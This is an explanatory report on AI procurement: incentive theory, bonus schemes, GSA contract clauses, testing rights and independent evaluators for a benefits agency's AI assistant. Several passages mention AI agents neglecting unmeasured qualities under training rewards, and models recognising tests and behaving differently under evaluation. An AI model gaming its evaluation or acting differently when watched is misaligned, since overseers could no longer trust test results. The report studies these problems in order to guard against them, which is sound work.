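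Gibbons notes that tasks don't compete for effort in this version. The integrator does no unmeasured work even without a bonus, so a bonus on a poor measure can't draw effort away from that work. Where tasks do compete, the agency should set the bonus lower than this formula gives.

A measure's past correlation with what the buyer wants is a poor guide to whether pay should depend on it. In Gibbons's example, a division's earnings and the firm's share price may both rise and fall with the business cycle, but paying managers for earnings encourages them to neglect the long run. Similarly, careful developers may do well both on a safety benchmark and in live use, but paying a developer to raise its benchmark score would not necessarily make live use safer.

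### Applying the theory to AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask model to the rewards that developers use in training. A self-driving car's designer can easily reward a fast journey without crashes or speeding, but can't easily reward the way drivers accommodate one another to keep traffic moving. They suggest that the designer may need to weaken the reward for a fast journey, and that it is sometimes better to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

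They also warn that the parts of a task may not be separable. This limits another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies, which is to give the measurable tasks to one worker, with stronger incentives, and the rest to another. The agency could pay the integrator for accuracy and hire a second firm, on a flat fee, to improve the assistant for people who write in a second language. But both firms would be working on the same model, and changes made for accuracy could undo the second firm's work.

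Unlike a contractor, which has its own interests before it signs anything, a model in training gets its goals from its designers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this difference, but argue that a conflict arises whenever the stated reward departs from what people want. They compare a robot with a human mover, each rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the human walks around it because law, custom and reputation fill the gap in the contract, but the robot has no such reason to avoid it. A narrow reward may therefore do more damage in training than a narrow bonus does in a contract between firms.

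Flat pay is also harder to apply to AI. In the economic model, the contractor does some work for a fixed fee, but a training reward that is the same for every action teaches an AI nothing. A designer can safely omit the reward for one behaviour only if the AI learns that behaviour in some other way.

Wang and Huang try to calculate the distortion. In their model, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among N qualities, of which the evaluation covers only K. Each quality is worth w to the buyer, and a measured quality also earns the agent a reward r. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour in place of the buyer's real aims. The agent gives a measured quality a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one a weight of (1 − λ)w. Dividing this weight by w gives a "distortion index". If λ = 0.5, w = 1 and r = 3, the index is 2 for a measured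 quality and 0.5 for an unmeasured one.

Wang and Huang conclude that the agent will neglect unmeasured qualities whatever training method the developer uses. This follows almost directly from their assumption that evaluation adds weight only to measured qualities. They also assume that each unit of effort improves just one quality, but grant that the distortion is smaller when the same effort improves several, as tidying the rules database might. They report no experiments, so the size of the effect in real systems is unknown.

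Their claim about agents with many tools is weaker. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, so the number of qualities plausibly grows with roughly the square of the number of tools, and evaluation budgets probably do not keep up. But their conclusion that the distortion therefore grows without limit does not follow from their assumptions.

A counterexample uses the weights above, one measured quality, and quality equal to the square root of effort. With two tools and three qualities, the agent loses 18% of the best possible value. With 14 tools and 105 qualities, it loses only 4%, because the single measured quality has little influence on where the effort goes. But if the reward for that quality grows with the number of qualities, so that r rises from 3 to 105, the loss is 81%. A buyer should therefore be wary of tying more money to a single score as a system becomes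 more complex.

The agency could not calculate the index for a closed product, because it cannot see the rewards used in training. Estimating λ also requires comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, which is difficult if the model recognises tests. But the agency can apply the same idea to its own contract by comparing how much it cares about each quality with how much of the payment depends on it. If privacy is one of its main concerns but the whole bonus depends on accuracy, the mismatch is obvious without calculation.

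### Evidence from other fields

Performance pay can work well when the job is simple. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a company that installed car windshields. Output rose when the company switched from salaries to paying for each windshield, partly because people worked harder and partly because it attracted and kept faster workers. Gibbons warns that few jobs are so narrow and easy to monitor, and suspects the same is true of contracts between firms. Car repair is harder to monitor, and Sears abolished commission in its repair shops in 1992 after mechanics had misled customers into authorising unnecessary work. Benefits advice is more like car repair than windshield fitting, because the customer often cannot tell whether the work was right.

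The English ambulance service shows both the power of strong incentives and their side effects. Every country in the UK adopted a target for ambulances to reach 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes. From 2002, England also made it a key part of published star ratings for ambulance trusts, the public bodies that run the service. A trust with no stars faced public shaming, and its chief executive could lose their job. The target therefore affected reputations and jobs, but not contract payments.

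England's target was for ambulance trusts to reach 75% of urgent calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that three of 32 trusts met it in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and in every year of that period one trust reached 75% of them within eight minutes. Wales had the same target for urgent calls but no star ratings. It missed the target, then lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005.

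Some of the improvement in English ambulance response times came from altered records. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites an official inquiry which found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In the altered data, the number of responses jumped at eight minutes and dropped just after. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening also varied between trusts, from under 10% to over 50%. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine.

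Their most serious example is a hospital eye department that met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The multitask model predicts this shift of effort.

Bevan and Hood also argue that ambulance trusts tried to reach 75% without going beyond it, since a better result earned nothing extra. The evidence for this is mixed. In Bevan and Hamblin's figures, the best result in the country stayed between 86% and 88% throughout, rather than falling towards the target. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, services later hit the target by sending several vehicles to the same call, and one in four vehicles was stood down before it arrived.

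Under the US Job Training Partnership Act, training agencies were rewarded for measured results and had some choice over when to record that a trainee had finished. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that timing these reports strategically diverted resources and damaged the programme's true goal. A buyer should therefore not assume that manipulated reporting is harmless.

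*A General Test of Gaming*, by Courty and Marschke, compares a measure's correlation with the organisation's true goal before and after the measure starts to count towards rewards. They infer gaming if the correlation falls, and their data from a public organisation show such a fall. The test needs an independent record of the true goal, which for the benefits agency could be errors found in randomly sampled conversations.

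Koning and Heinrich (2013) find some evidence that performance contracts raise measured performance, often with distortions, but little evidence on whether the contracts are effective overall. They also report that some governments have gone back to fixed payments.

Publishing results can also change behaviour without payment. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in which some Wisconsin hospitals had their quality rankings published, some received them privately and others received none. The hospitals with published rankings made significantly greater efforts to improve. They did not gain or lose market share, and managers of the hospitals that had done badly acted out of concern for their reputation. The agency could publish the assistant's error rates and keep the bonus small, although publication also gives the integrator a reason to game the figures.

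### Choosing a form of payment

Suppose the agency pays the integrator about $100,000 a month. It can pay the full amount regardless of results, or it can use a threshold, a graded scale, a holdback, the prospect of renewal or some combination.

Flat pay gives the integrator no financial reason to game the test or to favor measured work over unmeasured work, but it also offers no immediate reward for improving anything. It suits the parts of the job that the agency can judge only by reading conversations and talking to staff.

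A threshold scheme pays a fixed bonus if the assistant reaches a pass mark, while a graded scheme reduces the bonus for each error. The next table assumes a monthly test of 300 fresh, independent questions and a maximum bonus of $10,000. The threshold scheme pays the full bonus if the assistant gets no more than three answers wrong, and nothing otherwise. The graded scheme deducts $500 for each wrong answer until the bonus reaches zero.

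| True error rate | Average bonus, threshold | Average bonus, graded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $9,300 | $9,250 |
| 1% | $6,500 | $8,500 |
| 2% | $1,500 | $7,000 |
| 3% | $200 | $5,500 |
| 5% | Almost nothing | $2,600 |

An integrator that cuts its error rate from 5% to 3% gains only about $200 a month under the threshold, although claimants would get far fewer wrong answers. The graded scheme pays about $2,900 for the same improvement. The threshold pays most for improvement near the pass mark, which makes sense only if the agency cares much more about that range than about any other.

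Thresholds also encourage gambling. Suppose the assistant has a 3% error rate and the integrator is considering an update that is equally likely to lower the rate to 1% or raise it to 5%. The average number of errors would not change. The update would raise the expected bonus from $200 to about $3,250 under the threshold, but the expected bonus would stay at about $5,500 under the graded scale. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) proves more generally that the buyer does best with a bonus that rises in a straight line with output if the contractor can add risk at no cost, is indifferent to risk and cannot be made to pay money back.

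Contractors can also game timing. Gibbons points out that a contractor paid for reaching a yearly threshold has no reason to keep working once it passes that threshold. At Heinz, managers earned bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and payments to produce steady growth. A graded scale reduces these problems, but the agency can bring them back by basing each year's scale on the previous year's score, which would give the integrator a reason to hold back improvements. Bevan and Hood describe the same pattern among Soviet factory directors, who took care not to beat their targets by too much. The agency should therefore fix the scale for the whole contract.

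A buyer especially worried about bad outcomes may want deductions that become steeper as results get worse. Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter (2016), in *Incentive Contracts and Downside Risk Sharing*, reach roughly this conclusion for buyers such as food-safety regulators. For instance, the agency could deduct $300 for each of the first five errors and $800 for each one after that. Deductions are unsuitable for the most serious hazards, such as leaking a claimant's address, because the integrator could treat the deductions as a cost of doing business. An assistant that fails the separate pass mark for one of these hazards should not operate at all. Penalties for breaking the contract, which also depend on the chance of detection, are a separate matter.

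With a holdback, the agency keeps part of each payment until later evidence arrives. This lets it base payment on outcomes, such as wrong advice confirmed on appeal, as well as on test answers. If the agency holds back $5,000 each month and releases each amount six months later, it will usually be holding about $30,000. An integrator that borrows that amount at 10% a year would pay about $3,000 a year in interest, or 0.25% of its annual fee. A much larger holdback could deter small firms from bidding. The agency should take the figures on wrong advice from its own appeals records, although these will miss claimants who never realise that the advice was wrong.

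An agency can reward work that no contract can specify if the integrator understands that doing it well will help win renewal. Gibbons calls such an understanding a relational contract. It can cover anything both sides observe, even if they could not prove it in court, but it holds only while each side values the future relationship more than the gain from breaking its word. Suppose the integrator could save $8,000 a month for two years, or $192,000 in total, by neglecting unmeasured work, and expects a renewed contract to bring a profit of $360,000. The prospect of renewal deters the neglect only if neglect raises the chance of losing the renewal by more than 53 percentage points. The agency would have to notice the neglect and be willing to change supplier. If switching would take a year and interrupt the service, the integrator may reasonably expect renewal anyway.

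This agency could reasonably start with $85,000 a month in flat pay, up to $10,000 on the graded scale and $5,000 held back for appeals. The graded part should cover both harmful answers and needless refusals, and the renewal decision should draw on conversations that the agency's advisers have read. Neither the theory nor the evidence supports these exact amounts, but most of the fee is flat because a test can fully score only three of the ten things the agency wants.

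The agency can adjust the split by comparing the error rate on the test with the error rate in randomly sampled live conversations. If both fall by similar amounts, the agency has some reason to let more of the fee depend on the test. If the test error rate falls from 3% to 1% while the live rate stays at 3%, the agency should replace the test and shrink the bonus.

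## Writing testing rights, change notices and remedies into the contract

The benefits agency can compare test results with live results only if its contract lets it test the assistant. Some licences forbid this. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that was about to license a new generative AI platform under terms that banned the school from any "test or review" of the system, although it had its own AI committee and experts in AI governance. The vendor dropped the ban when the school asked it to in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that the school may have had more leverage than it expected, or that the ban may have been boilerplate.

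A ban on testing may also appear in online terms that nobody negotiates. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), part of the US government's purchasing rules, defines commercial supplier agreements to include terms that appear on a screen during a purchase or installation. A contract should therefore state that its testing clause overrides those terms.

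### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts for agencies across the US government. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause for AI contracts, numbered 552.239-7001. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI products in general. A second draft in June covered only large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that GSA issued the final clause on 28 September and that it took effect on 19 October. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, will follow.

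| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI in general | LLMs that process government data | Products with an LLM as a "material feature", if government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow set principles | A duty to ensure that the LLM follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
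| Suppliers covered | The contractor answers for every provider of the AI system | Separate clauses for four kinds of supplier | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap | A cap of 25% of the affected order |

The final clause overrides the contractor's commercial terms, according to a comparison of the June and final texts on Mondaq (2026), so a vendor can't use its standard licence to block a test the clause allows. But the clause does not apply where the LLM is incidental to the product, so an agency that buys such a product has to negotiate the right to test it.

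The government gives up less if it secures testing rights before signing the contract. Under the rules Koses sets out, officials may add new GSA terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the contractor something in return.

### The right to test

The March draft lets the government run automated assessments "at any time using its own benchmarks". They apply to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which prevents a contractor from offering a special test version. The contractor must also provide the tools and interfaces for running the tests. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final clause keeps the right to automated assessments and lists bias, truthfulness and safety among the things the government may assess.

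The benefits agency's own contract should also require its test accounts to look like ordinary claimants' accounts, so that the assistant cannot easily tell them apart. The integrator should agree not to block accounts for requesting forged documents, since the test depends on such requests. The contract should also specify who pays for usage. A search for rare leaks could take 30,000 conversations, and an integrator that charged for each one could make the right to test too expensive to use.

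### Keeping the questions secret and the method fixed

A test is less useful once the integrator has seen the questions, but the questions have to pass through the integrator's own system. The March draft addresses this by classifying the government's benchmarks, test data and methods as government data, which the contractor may not use to train models and must delete when the contract ends. The government also doesn't have to disclose the benchmarks. FedScoop's account of the final clause quotes the right to test but doesn't mention secrecy, so an agency that depends on secret questions should write these protections into its own order.

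Complete secrecy is unfair to the contractor. Under the March draft, the government "may" share the results, so it could suspend a product over a test that the contractor has never seen. The test may also be wrong, as OpenAI's audits of programming benchmarks showed. The benefits agency could disclose the questions that the assistant failed, let the integrator dispute them before an independent benefits lawyer, and then retire them. If the assistant fails six of 300 questions, the agency has to reveal only those six. It should still write new questions for the next test, because the integrator's logs may contain all 300.

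New questions every month seem to conflict with a frozen benchmark. The agency can resolve this by freezing the method and changing only the questions. A schedule to the contract would fix the following:

- the mix of topics and the difficulty of the questions
- the scoring rule and the pass mark
- the harness, including the number of attempts
- the procedure for correcting a faulty question

Human advisers could answer each new set first, so that the agency can replace a set that turns out to be unusually hard.

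The integrator may worry that the agency will change the questions after seeing the answers. To address this, the agency can send the integrator a cryptographic hash of the question file before each test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The integrator cannot read the questions from the hash, but in a dispute the independent lawyer can use it to check whether the file has changed.

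### Notice of changes

An assistant that passes a test in January may run on a different model in March. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists several deadlines that GSA's final clause sets for reporting changes. The contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the LLM. If the developer decides to retire the model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of the developer's notice.

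A separate rule in the March draft gives the contractor seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or weakens safety guardrails, and requires it to explain how it evaluated the change. The final clause keeps the seven-day limit. That is a long time for a busy service, since the benefits assistant would have about 4,600 conversations in seven days.

In the March draft, the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that never tests its updates may never have anything to report. The final clause, as FedScoop quotes it, covers a "material change that materially increases" bias, so a contractor could also dispute whether the change or its effect was material.

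The benefits agency could avoid both problems by listing the changes that always require notice: a new model version, new instructions, a changed filter or a new source of benefit rules. The integrator would have to rerun an agreed set of questions after each of these changes and send the results with the notice. It could record smaller changes in a log that the agency can read at any time. If a security repair is urgent, the integrator should be allowed to make it first and report it the next day.

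### Time to test a successor

Notice is of little use if the agency cannot test the new model before the old one is withdrawn. Under the March draft, the contractor would use "reasonable effort" to provide both models side by side for at least 30 days before a major version change and 15 days before a minor one. The draft does not define "major", so a developer could halve the period by numbering a major change as a minor one. The final clause requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide access to the successor when an outside developer retires a model. Legal 500's list of the final deadlines contains no minimum evaluation period, so an agency that wants 30 days to compare the models should ask for them in its order.

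Side-by-side access allows a more sensitive test, because both models can answer the same questions. Suppose the benefits agency gives both models 1,000 questions. The new model gets 18 questions wrong that the old one got right, and the old model gets six wrong that the new one got right. On the other 976, the models are either both right or both wrong. If the models were equally good, each of the 24 differing results would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to six would happen only about 2% of the time. The agency would have good reason to delay the change, even though the overall error rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points.

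Thirty days is enough for this comparison and for advisers to read some conversations, but too short to find errors that emerge only when claimants appeal. The agency could ask for the right to return to the old model for a further three months. The integrator can promise this only if the developer keeps the old model running, so it needs a matching promise in its own contract with the developer.

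### Access to records

To investigate a complaint, the agency needs to know which model answered the claimant, what instructions it had, and what information the assistant retrieved. The March draft includes logs and metadata in the data that the government owns. According to Mondaq, the final clause leaves both out of its definition of the LLM's outputs. It does require an audit trail with a summary of the steps that the system recorded, but MeriTalk notes that it does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

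A buyer should therefore name the records it wants. The most important one for the benefits agency is the model version used in each conversation, which the agency will need whenever test and live results differ.

The contract should also specify how long the integrator keeps the records. GSA's final clause requires contractors to preserve evidence for 90 days after a security incident. That is too short for wrong advice, which may be discovered on appeal six months later. The benefits agency might ask for a year. It might also restrict who may read the records, because they contain claimants' personal details.

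Some records will contain the integrator's or developer's trade secrets. The June draft exempted trade secrets from the duty to provide documents, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes. Such a broad exemption could let a contractor withhold test results that the buyer needs. The buyer can instead agree to keep the documents confidential, as in the March draft.

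### Duties for the integrator's suppliers

The benefits agency has no contract with the developer, so it depends on a flow-down clause, which obliges the integrator to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. The March draft, one of three versions GSA tried, makes the contractor responsible for any provider of the AI system. According to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026), the June draft added four clauses, for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including firms that may not be party to the main contract.

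Industry groups objected to the June version. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Such a developer may not know that a contractor has downloaded its model. FedScoop reports that an executive at Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship".

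GSA largely accepted that principle. The final clause extends only to subcontractors that handle government data, although the main contractor remains responsible for compliance. GSA also exempted fully open models from the rules on foreign control, but not models whose developers publish only the weights.

Nvidia's principle makes sense for protecting data but is less suitable for safety. If the integrator runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer never handles any claimant's data, so a clause like GSA's would not cover the developer. Yet the developer may be the first to learn that the model gives dangerous answers in long conversations. A downloaded model does not change without the integrator's knowledge, which removes much of the need for change notices. The benefits agency could require the integrator to monitor the developer's public safety notices and pass on anything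 relevant. If the integrator pays the developer for the model, their contract can also require the developer to report faults.

### Neutrality and undefined criteria

The most disputed part of GSA's drafts concerned political bias. In July 2025, an executive order required agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Memorandum M-26-04 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, dated 11 December 2025, implemented the order. The memo requires LLMs to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains that agencies must obtain enough information from vendors to judge whether a product complies. GSA's clause goes further by also letting the government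 run its own tests.

The Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, asked GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" towards the principles. Four civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also named the principles as one of their main concerns. GSA then cut the list of principles from the clause. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the underlying requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

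The final clause still allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what that meant, and worried that it could be code for refusing to work with a vendor whose content officials deemed ideological. Contractors must also still provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause would do much less harm, but said an agency could still use it to try to pressure a vendor.

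McSherry's objection also holds against the clause as a safety metric. A contractor cannot prepare for a test of "ideological content" without knowing what counts as a failure. If the questions are secret too, and the government can suspend the product at any time, the contractor has almost no way to show that a result is wrong. The government could keep its questions secret and still publish its definition of a failure, its scoring rule and a few examples.

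### Cure periods, suspension and termination

The contract has to say what happens when a test finds a fault. A cure period gives the contractor a fixed time to repair the fault before the buyer may end the contract. Crowell & Moring notes that the June draft required written notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause. Allowing time to cure is reasonable for ordinary errors, because a single bad result may be due to chance.

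But a retest also gives a bad product another chance to pass. For the assistant with a 2% error rate, one retest raises the chance of passing the 300-question test from about 15% to 27%. The benefits agency should allow only one retest per failure, use new questions, and make the retest longer than the original.

Suspension is quicker than termination. The March and June drafts allowed it "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", while the final clause allows it at any time. Anex-Ries welcomed the change because AI tools often behave in unexpected ways. A government that can suspend without proving a fault can act on an early warning, but it could also threaten suspension to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. The March draft does not say whether the government keeps paying during a suspension. A fair rule would stop payment if the contractor is at fault and continue it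 otherwise.

Suspension also hurts the buyer. An agency without enough human advisers to take over the conversations might keep using an assistant it should switch off. The contract should therefore allow smaller steps, such as turning off questions about evidence or returning to the previous version.

The agency might set out its remedies as follows.

| Event | First response | If it continues or happens again |
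|---|---|---|
| The assistant fails the monthly test | Written notice, 30 days to repair and one retest; the integrator repays part of that month's fee | Termination after three failed months in a year |
| The integrator changes the model without notice | Return to the previous version at the integrator's expense | Termination |
| The assistant leaks a claimant's details | Immediate suspension of access to claimants' records | Termination, with no further cure period |
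| The integrator blocks a test | The agency withholds payment until the test takes place | Termination |

European buyers can start from the EU's voluntary model clauses for AI procurement. These come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Buyers attach them to a main contract, which has to cover payment and liability, so a European agency would still have to write most of the terms in this table itself.

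### How large a loss deters shortcuts

A remedy deters a shortcut only if the contractor expects to lose more than it saves. Let S be the saving, L the loss if the buyer applies the remedy, and p the chance that the buyer detects the shortcut and applies it. A contractor that cares only about its average profit will avoid the shortcut if

p × L > S.

Suppose a contractor on a $4 million order can save $200,000 by skipping its own tests after each update. GSA's final clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the order, or $1 million. If the contractor risks losing the full $1 million, this remedy alone deters it from skipping the tests only when the chance of that loss is above 20%.

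The actual cost of removing the system may be much lower than the cap. The next table shows how large p must be if the decommissioning bill is the only loss.

| Saving | Bill of $1 million | Bill of $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 5% | 17% |
| $200,000 | 20% | 67% |
| $400,000 | 40% | No chance of detection is high enough |

The cap weakens deterrence only where the actual costs would exceed it. If removing the system cost $2.5 million, an 8% chance of paying would be enough to deter a contractor whose liability was uncapped. But a small firm might not survive a bill that large, and might decide not to bid. The March draft set no cap on the liability but applied it only if the contractor broke the Unbiased AI Principles, so it would not have deterred a contractor from skipping tests for leaks.

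p is easy to overestimate, because the contractor loses nothing unless the agency notices the shortcut, proves it and is willing to terminate. If the chances of these are 50%, 80% and 50%, p is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%. A free cure period lowers p further, because a contractor that can resume testing when caught and pay nothing loses only the price of the tests it should have run anyway the first time it is detected. Making the contractor repay the saving helps by raising its loss to L + S. With a bill of $1 million and a saving of $200,000, the necessary value of p falls from 20% to about 17%.

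Besides the cost of decommissioning, a contractor stands to lose future business. The benefits agency's integrator would save $192,000 over two years but risk a renewal profit of $360,000, so the threat of losing the renewal is enough to deter it only if p exceeds 53%. Suppose the contract also makes the integrator liable for the agency's losses, up to 25% of the $2.4 million in fees. If those losses reached the $600,000 limit, the integrator would risk $960,000, and p would only have to exceed 20%. If they came to $100,000, p would have to exceed 42%. The agency cannot close this gap with an enormous fixed penalty, because courts in many countries will reduce, or refuse to enforce, a sum far out of proportion to the buyer's interest.

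Raising the chance of detection may be easier. If each monthly check independently has a 2% chance of catching a shortcut, twelve checks have about a 22% chance of catching it. But repeating a check that cannot detect the shortcut adds nothing, so the agency would do better to vary its checks. For example, it could run new test questions one month and compare the integrator's update log with the model versions in the conversation records the next.

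## Hiring, paying and giving access to an outside evaluator

More varied checks raise the chance of catching a shortcut only if the evaluator reports what it finds. The benefits agency's evaluator could run every test correctly and still mislead the agency if the integrator chose the evaluator, pays it, or controls what it may see and publish.

### How the terms can bias a finding

The agency has seven things to settle before the evaluator starts work.

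| Decision | How it can bias the finding | A safer choice for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | The integrator can look for one with a lenient reputation | The agency selects it |
| Who pays | An evaluator that wants more work has reason to please whoever pays | The agency pays a flat fee, fixed in advance |
| Who sets the scope | The integrator can leave its weakest area out of the agreed questions | The agency sets the main questions and the evaluator may add others |
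| What access the evaluator gets, and for how long | Faults stay hidden in records it cannot open or tests it has no time to run | The deployed product, its logs and a minimum period |
| Whom it may interview | Managers can offer only staff who know little about a problem | The evaluator picks the staff and talks to them alone |
| Who may redact | The integrator can remove the evidence behind a conclusion | Redaction only for listed reasons, with each gap marked |
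| Who decides on publication | Bad reports stay in a drawer, so the published ones look too good | The agency gets the full report and publishes a summary whatever the result |

Stan Ventures, a marketing agency that summarised OpenAI's terms, reports that OpenAI pays outside assessors in money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to a positive result. An evaluator paid this way still has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be invited back.

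Refusing fees only partly protects an evaluator's independence, because access is also valuable. According to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR disclosed in one report that it has an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies because it works with unreleased models and uses AI products without paying for all the computing. METR says it otherwise takes no payment from these companies or their employees.

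Short deadlines can bias a finding too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists about one week for another evaluator, METR, to work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 and two weeks for its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year. Evaluators that run out of time usually err by missing faults, so a rushed evaluation tends to make a model look safer than it is.

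### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such terms matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases.

The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

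Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They divided 473 plants at random, leaving 240 under the old rules and moving 233 to new ones with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
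2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, half of them within ten days of the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

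The researchers also had the colleges take unannounced repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under it, presumably because these were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

Auditors under the new rules were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report compliance, a fall of about 80%. Readings under the old system were too low by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary, and the new system closed 50% to 70% of that gap. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

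About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules had also fallen by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put these plants at the greatest risk. Where nobody acts on the reports, more truthful audits might not reduce pollution.

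Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could undo the effect of flat pay by bribing the auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat readings. And random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. A buyer who copies only the cheapest change therefore shouldn't expect the same results.

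### Applying the design to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. A second team can measure the same chimney and expect about the same reading. But evaluators looking for deception in a model have to decide where to search and how to interpret what they find, so two careful evaluators may honestly disagree. Paying evaluators for accuracy could then reward them for reaching the same conclusions as whoever checks their work.

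Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable evaluators. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and more volunteered than the researchers could use. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told KPBS that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI. These organisations specialise, whereas Gujarat's auditors all did the same job in one state. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, says that few evaluators can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. A random draw among those qualified to examine a developer's monitoring software, for example, might include only two or three names.

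Evaluators and developers know each other because the field is small. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, thinks such ties are hard to avoid because people with the necessary expertise have usually met.

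A developer also has more to lose from a visit than a textile plant does. An evaluator inside an AI company may see model designs that a rival would pay a great deal for. Companies fear that evaluators will pass on such information, so they are likely to resist a stranger chosen at random. As a compromise, a regulator could let each developer strike out names before the draw if it states a conflict of interest or a security reason.

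The benefits agency has an easier task because its evaluator needs test accounts and logs rather than secret designs. The agency can pick the evaluator at random from a list of qualified firms, pay it a flat fee, and have a second firm re-mark a random 20% of the answers.

Suppose the assistant gets six of 300 questions wrong when the contract allows three. A friendly evaluator can turn this fail into a pass by marking three wrong answers as right. If the second marker recognises every wrong answer it sees, re-marking 60 answers (20%) has a 49% chance of catching at least one of the three, and re-marking 150 has an 88% chance. The 20% check works better against repeated favours. If the evaluator did the same in four different months, the check would have a 93% chance of catching it at least once.

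### The September pledges and the summer pilot

Outside evaluators have mostly examined models shortly before release, often from their own offices. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that the company would do the same.

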